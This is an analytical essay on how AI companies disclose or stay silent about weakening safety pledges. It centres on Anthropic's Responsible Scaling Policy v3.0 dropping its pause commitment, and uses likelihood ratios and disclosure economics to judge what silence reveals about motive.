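In a hypothetical case, a company rewrites a safety framework of 100 promises and weakens 20 of them. If it publishes no changelog, a reader who has a rough idea of how much changed will put the chance that any given promise is weaker at 20%, and she will probably check the ones she cares about. If the company instead publishes a changelog that names ten of the 20, she assumes the list is nearly complete and lowers her estimate of the total from 20 to 11. She then expects only one weaker promise among the 90 unlisted ones, a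 chance of about 1% for each, so she doesn't check. In fact, ten of those 90 are weaker, or about 11%.

The incomplete list was still useful, since an unlisted promise is safer than the average promise, at 11% against 20%. The list misleads her because she trusts it too much, and the companies encourage that trust. Twelve numbered entries and an admission that some tests ran three days late make the list look thorough. OpenAI's phrase "Key changes include" implies that the list is incomplete, but it is easy to miss.

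Omissions also mislead readers about a policy's direction when a company leaves out retreats more often than improvements. OpenAI's changelog has separate entries for its new kinds of report and new research categories, but none for the narrower tests or the optional audits. A reader who relied on it would underestimate how much the framework had changed and think it had become stricter than it had.

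An incomplete summary does much less harm if a complete comparison comes with it. Anyone who doubted that the May 2025 footnote was minor could read the changed words in the redline in a few minutes. OpenAI offered no redline with its announcement, so Adler had to compare two long documents with different structures. Anthropic's page lists redlines for version 2.2 and the three small updates of 2026, but not for the two large rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0. A redline is of little use for a full rewrite, so readers of those versions need a list of what became of each old promise, but none of the three companies has published one.

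## A reversal announced openly: Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the policy's best-known promise, which was to stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The same day it explained the new policy in a post, its chief science officer discussed the change with TIME, and the employee who had led the rewrite published a long defence of it under his own name. Nobody had to compare the old and new texts to discover the change. But some of these explanations were franker than others, and someone who read only the company's post could have missed that the promise was gone.

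### The promise and its exception

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this sentence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, quotes a firmer wording, in which Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels.

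Anthropic's 2023 promise let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception considerably. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and it would then press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that many people took the promise as binding and that the company failed to correct them.

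Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) calls the old pledges "implied unilateral commitments". "Implied" is a fair description of the sentence from 2023, but less so of the changelog of October 2024, where Anthropic said it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under that commitment, a company without adequate safeguards has to stop, even if the text doesn't use the word "pause".

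### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments are modest and include keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. The harder measures, such as security that could stop a government from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone.

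Suppose Anthropic develops a model that can squeeze two years of AI progress into one. Under the old policy it would have needed far stronger safeguards, and without them it would have had to stop or invoke the exception. Under version 3.0 its duty depends on its competitors:

| Situation when Anthropic has such a model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
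| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | To match their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No delay, but a published account of the risks and of its reasons for going ahead |

Anthropic wrote the new policy mainly for the situation in the last row, which it says has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. If the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, it must describe how their models and safeguards compare with its own and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the account. Williams and Freund say Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if others were careless, but now starts with weaker ones and adds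 to them if others are careful or far behind.

The published accounts, called Risk Reports, are due every three to six months and also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments".

### Who named the dropped promise?

Anthropic said in its post that the policy had changed, and described what the first version was for, what had and hadn't worked, and what was new. But it did not use the word "pause" or state the promise it was withdrawing. Readers who knew the old policy could infer the withdrawal from the phrase "more realistic unilateral commitments". Other readers would have learned only that the company had restructured a document and added two kinds of report.

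Anthropic was plainer in the policy's introduction, where it wrote that it had previously committed to bringing the risks from its models down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", and that it was changing this. That commitment is the dropped pledge, though the wording makes it sound firmer than it was, since the footnoted exception concerned what other developers did.

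TIME, citing company officials, reported that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a wiki entry on the story, gives the story's publication time as 3 p.m. on the day of the release. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's officials discussed the change on the day they made it, whereas OpenAI's email about its military-use ban came after a reporter had found the deletion.

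Karnofsky was the most direct, calling the move away from pausing "the biggest change of RSP v3" and saying that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He said these were his own views, not the company's.

| Where readers could look | Says the policy changed | Names the promise to pause | Admits a retreat | Gives a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's post | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
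| Introduction to the policy | Yes | In other words | Yes | Yes |
| Changelog | Yes | No | No | Only through a link |
| TIME | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karnofsky's post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Together, these make the change an announced reversal. The post alone would have been a partial acknowledgement. OpenAI was clearer on this one point in April 2025, when it announced that it had removed persuasion from its safety framework, though it gave up far less.

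Anthropic left the key sentence to journalists, who did not always get it right. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the old policy Anthropic would have stopped training a model past the threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The old policy required adequate safeguards and acceptable risk, a lower standard than certainty.

#### The changelog and the smaller deletions

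The changelog was the weakest part of the announcement. In version 3.0, Anthropic renewed its promise to record there how each version differs from the last. The entry for version 2.0 has eleven headed paragraphs. In the entry for version 2.1, Anthropic explicitly wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to prepare tests for each safety level in advance. For version 3.0, it called the update a comprehensive rewrite and linked to the post, but it listed no differences and provided no redline. On a strict reading, the company fell short of its own rule about disclosing changes, even though it was otherwise more open about this update than about any other.

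Anthropic's other deletions went almost unnoticed beside the dropped promise to pause. Williams and Freund found that the company had removed radiological and nuclear risks from its thresholds without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer think these risks likely to reach catastrophic scale, which could well be right.

Anthropic also dropped a duty that it had publicly described two weeks earlier. On 10 February it wrote that once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, the policy would require an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below this threshold, but said it was becoming difficult to be confident of this. Version 3.0 has neither the threshold nor the duty. The practical loss could be small, since much of the same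 analysis may appear in the Risk Reports. But Anthropic did not mention either deletion in its post, so by the four questions both are silent edits within an announced reversal.

### Could an outsider check the reasons?

Anthropic gave three reasons in its post: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It added in the policy that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the world may be less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

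The claim about governments is easy to check, since laws are public. The February statement about Claude Opus 4.6, which predates the rewrite, partly supports the claim about unclear tests. In biology, Anthropic said its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high, and called the results ambiguous. Karnofsky said the results of a large randomised trial were forthcoming, so on the day of the announcement readers had to take at least part of this on trust.

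On safeguards, Anthropic quoted a public report in which the research institute RAND calls SL5, a security standard meant to resist the most capable attackers in the world, "currently not possible". But Anthropic recommends that the industry meet only roughly SL4, one level lower, even for the most dangerous models in its table. RAND's verdict on SL5 therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic could not have met the standard it recommends. Karnofsky's argument is more relevant. He thought the only plausible ways to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years were to pause development, possibly for years, or to limit the company's business so much that the effect would be similar.

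Karnofsky also gave a reason that is missing from Anthropic's post. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down under its own policy, at enormous cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model lacked the dangerous ability or that the safeguards were on track. When test results are ambiguous, evaluators have a strong motive to avoid the answer that would halt the company. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Outsiders can't check whether he is right about that or about the pressure, because both depend on conversations inside the company. His account is credible mainly because it is embarrassing, though it also helps his case for the change.

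Version 3.0 may only change which judgment is under pressure. Anthropic now has to delay if it has clear evidence of a lead, and it judges that evidence itself. A company that wants to proceed can overrate its competitors' models instead of underrating its own. Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard to know how capable competitors' models are, especially the unreleased ones.

Karnofsky said he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, which only colleagues can confirm. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had declared any model dangerous enough to trigger a pause. With the security footnote in version 2.2, by contrast, it changed the rule eight days before releasing a model under it. Karnofsky wrote that he wanted to avoid a change at the last possible moment, which would have signaled to other companies that they could scrap such promises as soon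 as they became inconvenient.

### How readers received it

Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, by Shakeel Hashim, accepted much of Anthropic's logic. Hashim wrote that if OpenAI is willing to release something dangerous, Anthropic does not make things much worse by releasing its own. But he thought the original policy had stood for the principle that nobody should build what they cannot confidently make safe, and he declared that principle dead. Anthropic repeatedly said it "cannot" commit to certain measures alone, and Hashim said "will not" would be more accurate.

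He was right about pausing. A company can always stop training a model, even though nobody can build security that is beyond current technology. Anthropic chose not to promise to stop because it expected to lose more than the world would gain. Kaplan made a similar argument to Hashim, saying that a company that simply stopped while others went ahead would have no "real credibility to talk about risks at all". That was a reason for deciding against the promise, but the word "cannot" makes the decision look like an impossibility.

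Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive as they studied the text. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last because they already doubted Anthropic would ever pause. They still saw a loss, because a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more scrutiny than one that publishes a report admitting high risk and carries on. They also feared other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports.

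In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that it had still broken them, that people had relied on them, and that admitting this does not spare a company the consequences. In the stricter sense used here, Anthropic changed the pledge rather than broke it, because nobody has shown that it trained or released a model in violation of the old rule. That distinction is little comfort to an engineer who joined because of the promise. Two days later, Mowshowitz concluded that the new policy was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

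Karnofsky had asked readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He said he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 had he known how people would treat later changes. He has a point, because a company that expects punishment for every correction will promise very little. But if a company can drop a pledge whenever the merits seem to favour it, outsiders still depend almost entirely on the company's judgement, which is what they wanted the pledge to prevent.

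### What the announcement made possible

Critics could respond to Anthropic's reasons immediately. Williams and Freund pointed out that if the problem is collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic must campaign harder for regulation than it had. A commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected the company to weaken its commitments and was more saddened that Karnofsky, as they saw it, was evading responsibility for regulation. Had Anthropic deleted the promise silently, critics would first have had to find the deletion and then guess the reasons for it.

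Anthropic also revised the text after readers noticed two unclear passages, and it credited them when it published version 3.1 on 2 April, 37 days after the release. One passage set a threshold of two years' progress in one year, which could have meant either that AI capabilities as a whole advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic confirmed that it meant the first. This is probably harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the rate of progress.

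The other passage restored a mention of pausing, but no obligation to do so. Anthropic now stated that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. It said this had always been true, which was correct, since a company can pause whether or not its own policy provides for it.

Anthropic used that freedom later the same year. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The report was based on an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down. He added in brackets that if Anthropic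 ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This resembles the 2023 promise, but it has no thresholds and appears in a personal essay, which binds the company less than a published policy would.

The pause is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back after dropping the pledge. It doesn't show that the pledge was unnecessary. Holding back a release is a smaller step than stopping training, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants.

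The public can also follow the replacement goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or changed. In February, for example, Anthropic set a goal to develop, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. On 19 October it reported that it had completed the goal on 6 October. Readers can compare this claim with the original goal, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met. Version 3.2, of 29 April, added some outside scrutiny by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

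### Is candour a form of image management?

A sceptic could say that Anthropic handled the reversal as public relations. It chose the day, spoke to a major magazine, and in its post presented a withdrawn promise as a policy that "amplifies what worked". The news also came out in the week of its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hashim noted that admiring headlines about that dispute had drawn attention away from it. So many people watched this policy that they would probably have noticed a silent deletion within days, so the company may have announced the change because being caught would have done it more harm. Even critics thanked it for its honesty.

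Most of that can be true and the announcement can still be useful. Readers who know which promise was dropped can act on that, whatever the company hoped to gain by telling them. A better test is whether the company disclosed things that hurt it. Anthropic's post does poorly on this test because it leaves out the one sentence that made headlines. Karnofsky's does much better, because it includes two statements that someone concerned only with Anthropic's image would be unlikely to volunteer. He reported pressure on the company's risk assessments, and he wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

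Announcing the change openly did not end criticism of it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) describes a public exchange in October, eight months after the announcement, in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among nine complaints about the company. Amodei replied at length, listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money.

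## What silence about an earlier pledge reveals about motive

Critics often treat a silent edit as a confession. They reason that a company with a good reason for dropping a promise would have given it, so a company that said nothing must have had something to hide. Set out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. The people who edited the page remembered the pledge.
2. They knew that the edit weakened it.
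3. They could have told readers so at little cost.
4. They said nothing, so they must have expected objections.
5. A company that had honestly changed its mind would have explained itself.
6. This company did not explain itself, so it had not honestly changed its mind.

The argument has two conclusions, that the company expected objections and that its change of mind was insincere. Proving the first is not enough to prove the second, because a company can expect an outcry over a decision it believes in, just as a manager can dread announcing job cuts that she sincerely thinks are necessary.

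### Did the company know what it was deleting?

In the invented example, a company promised outside testers thirty days with every new model and then cut the promise from its safety page. The employee who rewrote the page may have joined last month and never heard why the promise was there, since what one department knows often doesn't reach another.

An editor who replaces "at least thirty days" with "where practical" has to read the original words, so she can't plausibly say she forgot the pledge. Forgetting is a more plausible excuse when a sentence disappears during the redesign of a whole site, as may have happened to Anthropic's list of White House commitments. Google's list of excluded applications was so famous that the people who worked on the 2025 principles can hardly have forgotten it.

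She might also have remembered the promise and thought the new wording meant the same, as people often do when they simplify a text. That explanation becomes less likely if the company later says it wanted the freedom the edit gave it, as OpenAI did after deleting its military-use ban. Without such a statement, the size of the change is the best guide. An editor is much more likely to overlook that "every major release" promises less than "every release" than to overlook a change from thirty days to none.

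### Would it have been cheap to say so?

A changelog entry takes only a few minutes to write, but a company may have other reasons to leave a change out. It may make hundreds of small edits a year, and listing them all would make the few that matter hard to find. Lawyers may want to approve any sentence that admits a retreat, because a customer or regulator could quote it later. A candid entry might also cause a week of bad headlines.

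Avoiding clutter and saving writing time are innocent reasons for silence because they have nothing to do with how the public would react, but they are minor concerns for a company that already keeps a log. Bad headlines can do much more harm, but a company that stayed silent to avoid them expected objections, which is what the critic set out to prove. The risk of bad headlines does weaken the claim that the company was insincere, because they are just as harmful to a company that believes in its decision.

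### Other reasons to say nothing

Some companies never announce edits. In others, the policy and communications teams each assume the other will do it. An outsider can test these explanations by looking at the company's other edits. If the company has never announced a change, its silence about this one is almost no evidence of motive. If it announced five improvements last year but said nothing about a retreat, habit does not explain the difference.

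A company may also be unsure whom it would upset. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, consider a speaker who does not know what the audience wants to hear, so any clear statement pleases some listeners and puts off others. An AI company that drops a ban on military work is in this position, since the news might please a defence ministry and anger the company's engineers. A company that keeps quiet for this reason expects some people to object but may also expect others to approve.

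A company can also expect objections without thinking they are right. It may believe the change is harmless but fear that reporters will misdescribe it. That fear is reasonable, since the press misdescribed OpenAI's tax filings in 2026. Evidence that a company expected an outcry therefore doesn't show what it thought of its decision.

### How far silence should move a reader

Outsiders can rarely be certain about any of this, but they can ask how much more likely silence is if the company wanted the change to go unnoticed than if its editors thought it trivial. This is called a likelihood ratio. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, so the numbers in the following examples are invented.

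In a hypothetical set of 200 edits that weaken a pledge, companies wanted 100 to go unnoticed and considered the other 100 trivial. If they say nothing about 80% of the first group and 50% of the second, there are 80 silent edits from the first group and 50 from the second. Companies therefore wanted 80 of the 130 silent edits, or 62%, to go unnoticed.

The likelihood ratio here is 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6. A reader multiplies her starting odds by this ratio, so even odds become 1.6 to 1, which is again 62%. She has learned something, but far less than the word "confession" implies, because companies often say nothing about changes they think unimportant.

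Suppose the company published a changelog that lists smaller changes but omits this one. Editors who recorded a corrected heading would nearly always record a shortened testing period too, even if they thought it unimportant, so the probability that they would omit it is perhaps 0.05. A company that wanted to hide the change might omit it half the time and describe it vaguely the other half, so the probability of omission is 0.5. The ratio is now 10, which turns even odds into 10 to 1, or a 91% probability that the company wanted to hide the change.

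A company with something to hide has a 0.5 probability of behaving this way, compared with 0.8 for staying silent in general. This behavior is still much stronger evidence that the company is hiding something, because an innocent company would be very unlikely to do this. Critics who argue only that a guilty company would have kept quiet leave out the probability that an innocent company would have done the same.

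The result also depends on what the reader believed beforehand:

| Chance she gave, before looking, that the company wanted the change to go unnoticed | After plain silence (ratio 1.6) | After a changelog that lists smaller changes and omits this one (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 53% |
| 50% | 62% | 91% |
| 80% | 86% | 98% |

A starting estimate of 10% may be sensible for a random page edit, since most edits concern names, dates and layout. It is too low for an edit that made the news, because reporters do not write about trivial edits.

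The figure of 0.05 is the most doubtful. In a complete rewrite, the changelog's drafters may lose track of what happened to each old promise. If they overlook a change of this size 20% of the time, the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and even odds rise to only 71%. OpenAI's April 2025 changelog did not mention the weaker promises on outside audits and fine-tuned tests. How suspicious that omission looks depends largely on how easily an honest drafter could have missed them.

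### Why silence should be bad news in theory

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may leave the box unlabelled, but he may not lie. If the box is labelled "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If the box has no label, she should conclude that it is empty.

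The same reasoning applies to the thirty-day promise. Suppose readers know that several companies have cut their testing periods, but not by how much. The company that still gives testers 25 days has good reason to disclose it, because otherwise readers will group it with companies that give ten days or none. Once it does, the average among the silent companies is lower, so the company that gives 20 days wants to disclose too. This continues until only the company that gives no time has nothing to gain by disclosing. A rational reader therefore assumes the worst that is consistent with what a company has told her.

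Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when the salesman has withheld something.

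A silent edit usually fails the second condition. A buyer can see that a box has no label, but a first-time visitor to a policy page sees what looks like a complete document and has no reason to suspect that a sentence is missing. Companies face pressure to disclose an edit only when archives and trackers make discovery likely. The theory therefore supports suspicion of a silent edit once somebody has found it, but it also implies that companies have little reason to announce edits that nobody will find.

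Milgrom also describes a version of the game in which the interested party reports only the information that most favours his case. That version is much closer to a changelog that lists every new safeguard but omits the commitments the company has weakened or dropped.

### When silence is not bad news

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that silence is weaker evidence when the audience cannot tell whether the silent party knows anything. In the apple example, suppose one seller in four has not counted his apples and cannot prove that he hasn't. A buyer who sees an unlabeled box can no longer conclude that it is empty, because the seller may not have counted.

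If a quarter of sellers never count their apples and every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, sellers who do count will label boxes with more than about 33 apples and leave the others blank. Half the blank boxes then come from sellers who never counted, and these hold 50 apples on average. The other half come from sellers who counted fewer than about 33, and these hold about 17 on average. The average blank box therefore holds about 33. A seller who counts ten apples benefits from leaving his box blank, because buyers cannot distinguish him from the sellers who never counted.

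A company may say nothing about an earlier pledge because the editor didn't realise that her rewrite weakened it. As long as this can happen, a company that weakened a pledge knowingly can pass the change off as an oversight, so it matters a great deal whether the company remembered the pledge and understood the edit. The harder it is to believe that nobody noticed, the closer a reader should come to assuming the worst.

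Sometimes those with the best news also stay silent. Bond and Zeng cite a study in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from the worst. An excellent restaurant may assume that its customers already trust its kitchen. Similarly, a company with a strong reputation for safety might see no need to explain a small edit, although this excuse is weaker for larger edits.

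An audience can even take silence as good news if it expects a company to report everything bad. Someone who has for years watched a company log its retreats from pledges can reasonably take a month with no entries to mean there were none. If she then finds a retreat the company didn't log, she has to doubt the earlier empty months too.

### How people read silence in experiments

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. As the theory predicts, players disclosed favourable information and tended to withhold unfavourable information. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least until they got repeated feedback.

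The players who held the information seemed to understand this. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Withholding information worked because enough receivers interpreted silence too generously. An article on VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers to "understand the sound of silence".

Readers of company policies are probably worse placed to interpret silence than the receivers in this experiment. The receivers knew there was something to disclose, and some of them learned after each round how wrong their guesses had been. Someone who relies on a usage policy may never learn that it changed, so she may never get the feedback that would teach her to be suspicious. A company that understands this has a motive to stay silent whenever a change is unwelcome. However, the experiment used an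 artificial, low-stakes game, and it measured how people treat withheld facts in general, not withdrawn promises.

### What makes silence more telling

A company that has promised to log changes cannot excuse an omission by saying that it never announces edits or that logging them was nobody's job. Anthropic has made this promise about its safety framework, so an omission there is stronger evidence of concealment than one by a company that promised nothing. But a broken promise to log changes does not always indicate concealment. Anthropic also left the end of its promise to pause out of the changelog, while discussing it openly elsewhere.

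Selective omission is usually stronger evidence, as the ratio of 10 in the example suggests. If a company left out three retreats and three improvements, the drafters were probably careless. Carelessness is a less likely explanation if it left out three retreats and no improvements, because if each omission were equally likely to be a retreat or an improvement, all three would be retreats only one time in eight.

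An evasive answer to a direct question can reveal motive because, once a reporter has quoted the old sentence and asked what happened to it, the company can no longer have forgotten the pledge and could give a straight answer in one line. OpenAI's spokesperson, for example, declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. But spokespeople often avoid definite answers out of habit or because they lack the authority to give them. Evasion is also evidence about what the company wanted after someone found the edit, which may differ from what its editors wanted when they made it. A direct reply counts in the company's favour, as when Jack Clark wrote that Anthropic still followed the White House commitments.

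Carelessness is a less natural explanation when a company gives a misleading purpose for an edit, such as "Updated for clarity", because somebody had to choose the words. But the description may be true of most of the page. A writer who had spent weeks simplifying OpenAI's usage policy might have called it clearer without thinking about the military.

The ratios for several of these features can be multiplied only if the features are independent within each hypothesis, and often they are not. If the omission has a ratio of 10 and the misleading statement of purpose a ratio of 3, multiplying them gives 30, which turns even odds into a probability of 97%. But an editor who honestly thinks she has only clarified a page will leave the change out of the changelog and also write "updated for clarity". Both follow from the same mistake, so the note adds little to the omission. An evasive answer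 from someone else a week later adds more, because the editor's mistake does not explain it.

### Would an honest company have explained itself?

The argument so far concerns only whether the company expected objections. To conclude that it was insincere, the critic must also claim that an honest company would have explained itself. This claim has some support, because a company that sincerely changed its mind can hope to persuade people with its real reasons, while one that invented its reasons afterwards has less to gain from debating them. But audiences often react badly when someone openly changes their mind, so an honest company might also stay silent.

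The psychologists Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt tested whether people judge a leader more harshly for abandoning a moral position than for abandoning a practical one. They ran fifteen online experiments with more than 5,500 Americans aged 18 to 77, according to Medical Xpress' *Mind changing can be risky* (2017).

*Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one experiment in which nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a stance on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some participants read that the politician had a moral reason, such as "it's a matter of justice", and others read a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. After rating the politician, participants learned that he or she had switched sides, read a moral or practical reason for the switch, and rated the politician again.

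Politicians who had started from a moral position came out worse. Across the fifteen experiments the results were as follows:

| Compared with leaders who began with a practical reason, leaders who began with a moral one seemed | Experiments that measured this | Effect in the predicted direction | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hypocritical | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Less effective | 15 | 14 | 5 |
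| Less worthy of support | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The evidence is strongest for the finding on hypocrisy. Fradera calls the effect modest, which explains why some single experiments did not detect it, and reports that an analysis of the pooled data strongly supported the main findings. The evidence on effectiveness is weaker, since only a third of the experiments found a significant difference.

The researchers tried hard to eliminate the effect, but it persisted when the leader appealed to the same moral value before and after the change, when the leader did not depend on popular support, and when participants believed that morality is relative. Even people who agreed with the new position thought the leader hypocritical, though slightly less so than others did. Participants did not see the leaders as more courageous or flexible for changing position. The effect also appeared with business leaders,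 including a manager who had to decide on an environmentally friendly supply system.

Participants judged the leader less harshly when the leader traced the change to a transformative personal experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row. They still thought the leader hypocritical but, according to Fradera, more courageous. Adams, in *U professor's study illustrates risks for a leader who changes mind*, reports that attributing the change to circumstances outside the leader's control helped too, though less. An AI company can seldom claim a transformative experience, but it can often point to outside circumstances, such as competitors that did not slow down. Google and Anthropic both did so.

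#### Do the experiments apply to companies?

In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* (2023), the philosopher Kyle Fritz doubts that the results carry over to real leaders. Fritz argues that a genuine change of mind is not hypocritical, and that the experiments left out the details people normally use to recognise one. Participants read a few lines of text by a stranger, without knowing what the leader stood to gain, whether he had often changed his mind before, or how he had behaved over the years.

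Fritz also points to studies in which explanations did help. In one, a fictional president who backed down from a threat lost less support if he explained why this served the national interest. But the study made it clear that backing down had been the right decision, and it concerned foreign policy rather than a moral conviction. Research on 23 democracies over forty years found that voters tolerated changes of position on practical questions such as the economy but punished changes on questions of principle.

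An AI company's promise not to build weapons looks like a moral commitment, while a promise to give testers thirty days is largely practical. If audiences treat companies as they treat politicians, a company that sincerely changed its mind about the testing period had less to fear from explaining the change than one that sincerely dropped its objection to weapons. Silence about the testing period is then slightly better evidence of insincerity than silence about weapons.

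Fritz deliberately leaves out business leaders, and the experiments compared moral pledges with practical ones rather than open reversals with silent ones. Every participant learned that the leader had changed position. The results therefore suggest that people think less of leaders who openly reverse a position, which gives a sincere company a motive to hide a reversal. They do not show that hiding it works, because nobody tested how people judge a leader after discovering an unannounced reversal.

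Fritz writes that politicians who have sincerely changed their minds may fear being called hypocrites so much that they keep pretending to hold the old view. Audiences that punish every change of mind can therefore produce the hypocrisy they object to. A company with the same fear might edit its policy page and hope nobody notices.

### Why silence says little about sincerity

Another example with invented numbers can show how this affects the odds. Of 200 companies, 100 sincerely changed their minds about a pledge and 100 did not. Ninety of the insincere companies expect objections, and so do 70 of the sincere ones, because they know how audiences react. Companies that expect objections stay silent with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.5.

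Of the insincere companies, 77 stay silent, 72 because they expect objections and five for other reasons. Of the sincere companies, 71 stay silent, 56 because they expect objections and 15 for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is 77 to 71, or about 1.08, so silence is almost no evidence about sincerity, raising the probability that a company is insincere only from 50% to 52%.

Stronger evidence of concealment adds little to the case that a company was insincere. Suppose a changelog listed smaller changes and omitted this one. With the earlier probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, the likelihood ratio for expecting objections is still 10, but the ratio for insincerity is only about 1.25, which raises a 50% probability of insincerity to 55%. An internal email proving that the company expected an outcry would raise the ratio for insincerity to 90 to 70, or 1.29, and the resulting probability to 56%.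 More evidence about expected objections can't raise it further, because most sincere companies expected objections too.

A critic can reply that sincere companies are more willing to face criticism, since they have a case to make. If sincere companies that expect objections stay silent with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, then 57 sincere companies stay silent against 77 insincere ones. The ratio is 1.35, so silence raises the probability of insincerity from 50% to 57%. Silence would be strong evidence of insincerity only if nearly all sincere companies explained themselves. That is hard to believe, because explanations rarely removed the charge of hypocrisy in experiments.

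It is also not obvious what sincerity means for a company. It would naturally mean that the people who made the decision believed the reasons they would have given for it, but people easily come to believe what suits them. In the dispute over Anthropic's late change to its security rules, Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the company against Greenblatt but conceded that biased judgement could also produce such a change. A safety team that needs to release a model next week may persuade itself that a rule was always too strict. A reader would be right to distrust that conclusion even if the team sincerely believed it.

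Other facts are better evidence about sincerity. Fritz suggests asking what the leader stood to gain, how quickly the change came and whether there have been others like it. For a company, this could mean checking whether it signed a contract that the old rule forbade, how soon it did so, and whether all its recent changes of mind saved it money. None is conclusive, since a change can be both profitable and right, but a reader can look for them whether or not the company announced the change.

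Critics can object to a silent edit without proving bad motives. Greenblatt replied to Cotton-Barratt that much of the point of a safety policy is to let people comment on it in advance and press for a better one. People lose that opportunity when they do not know a policy has changed, whatever the editors' motives.

### What an announcement proves

A company that names an earlier promise and says it is withdrawing it shows that it remembered the promise and knew the edit weakened it, while a silent edit leaves both points open.

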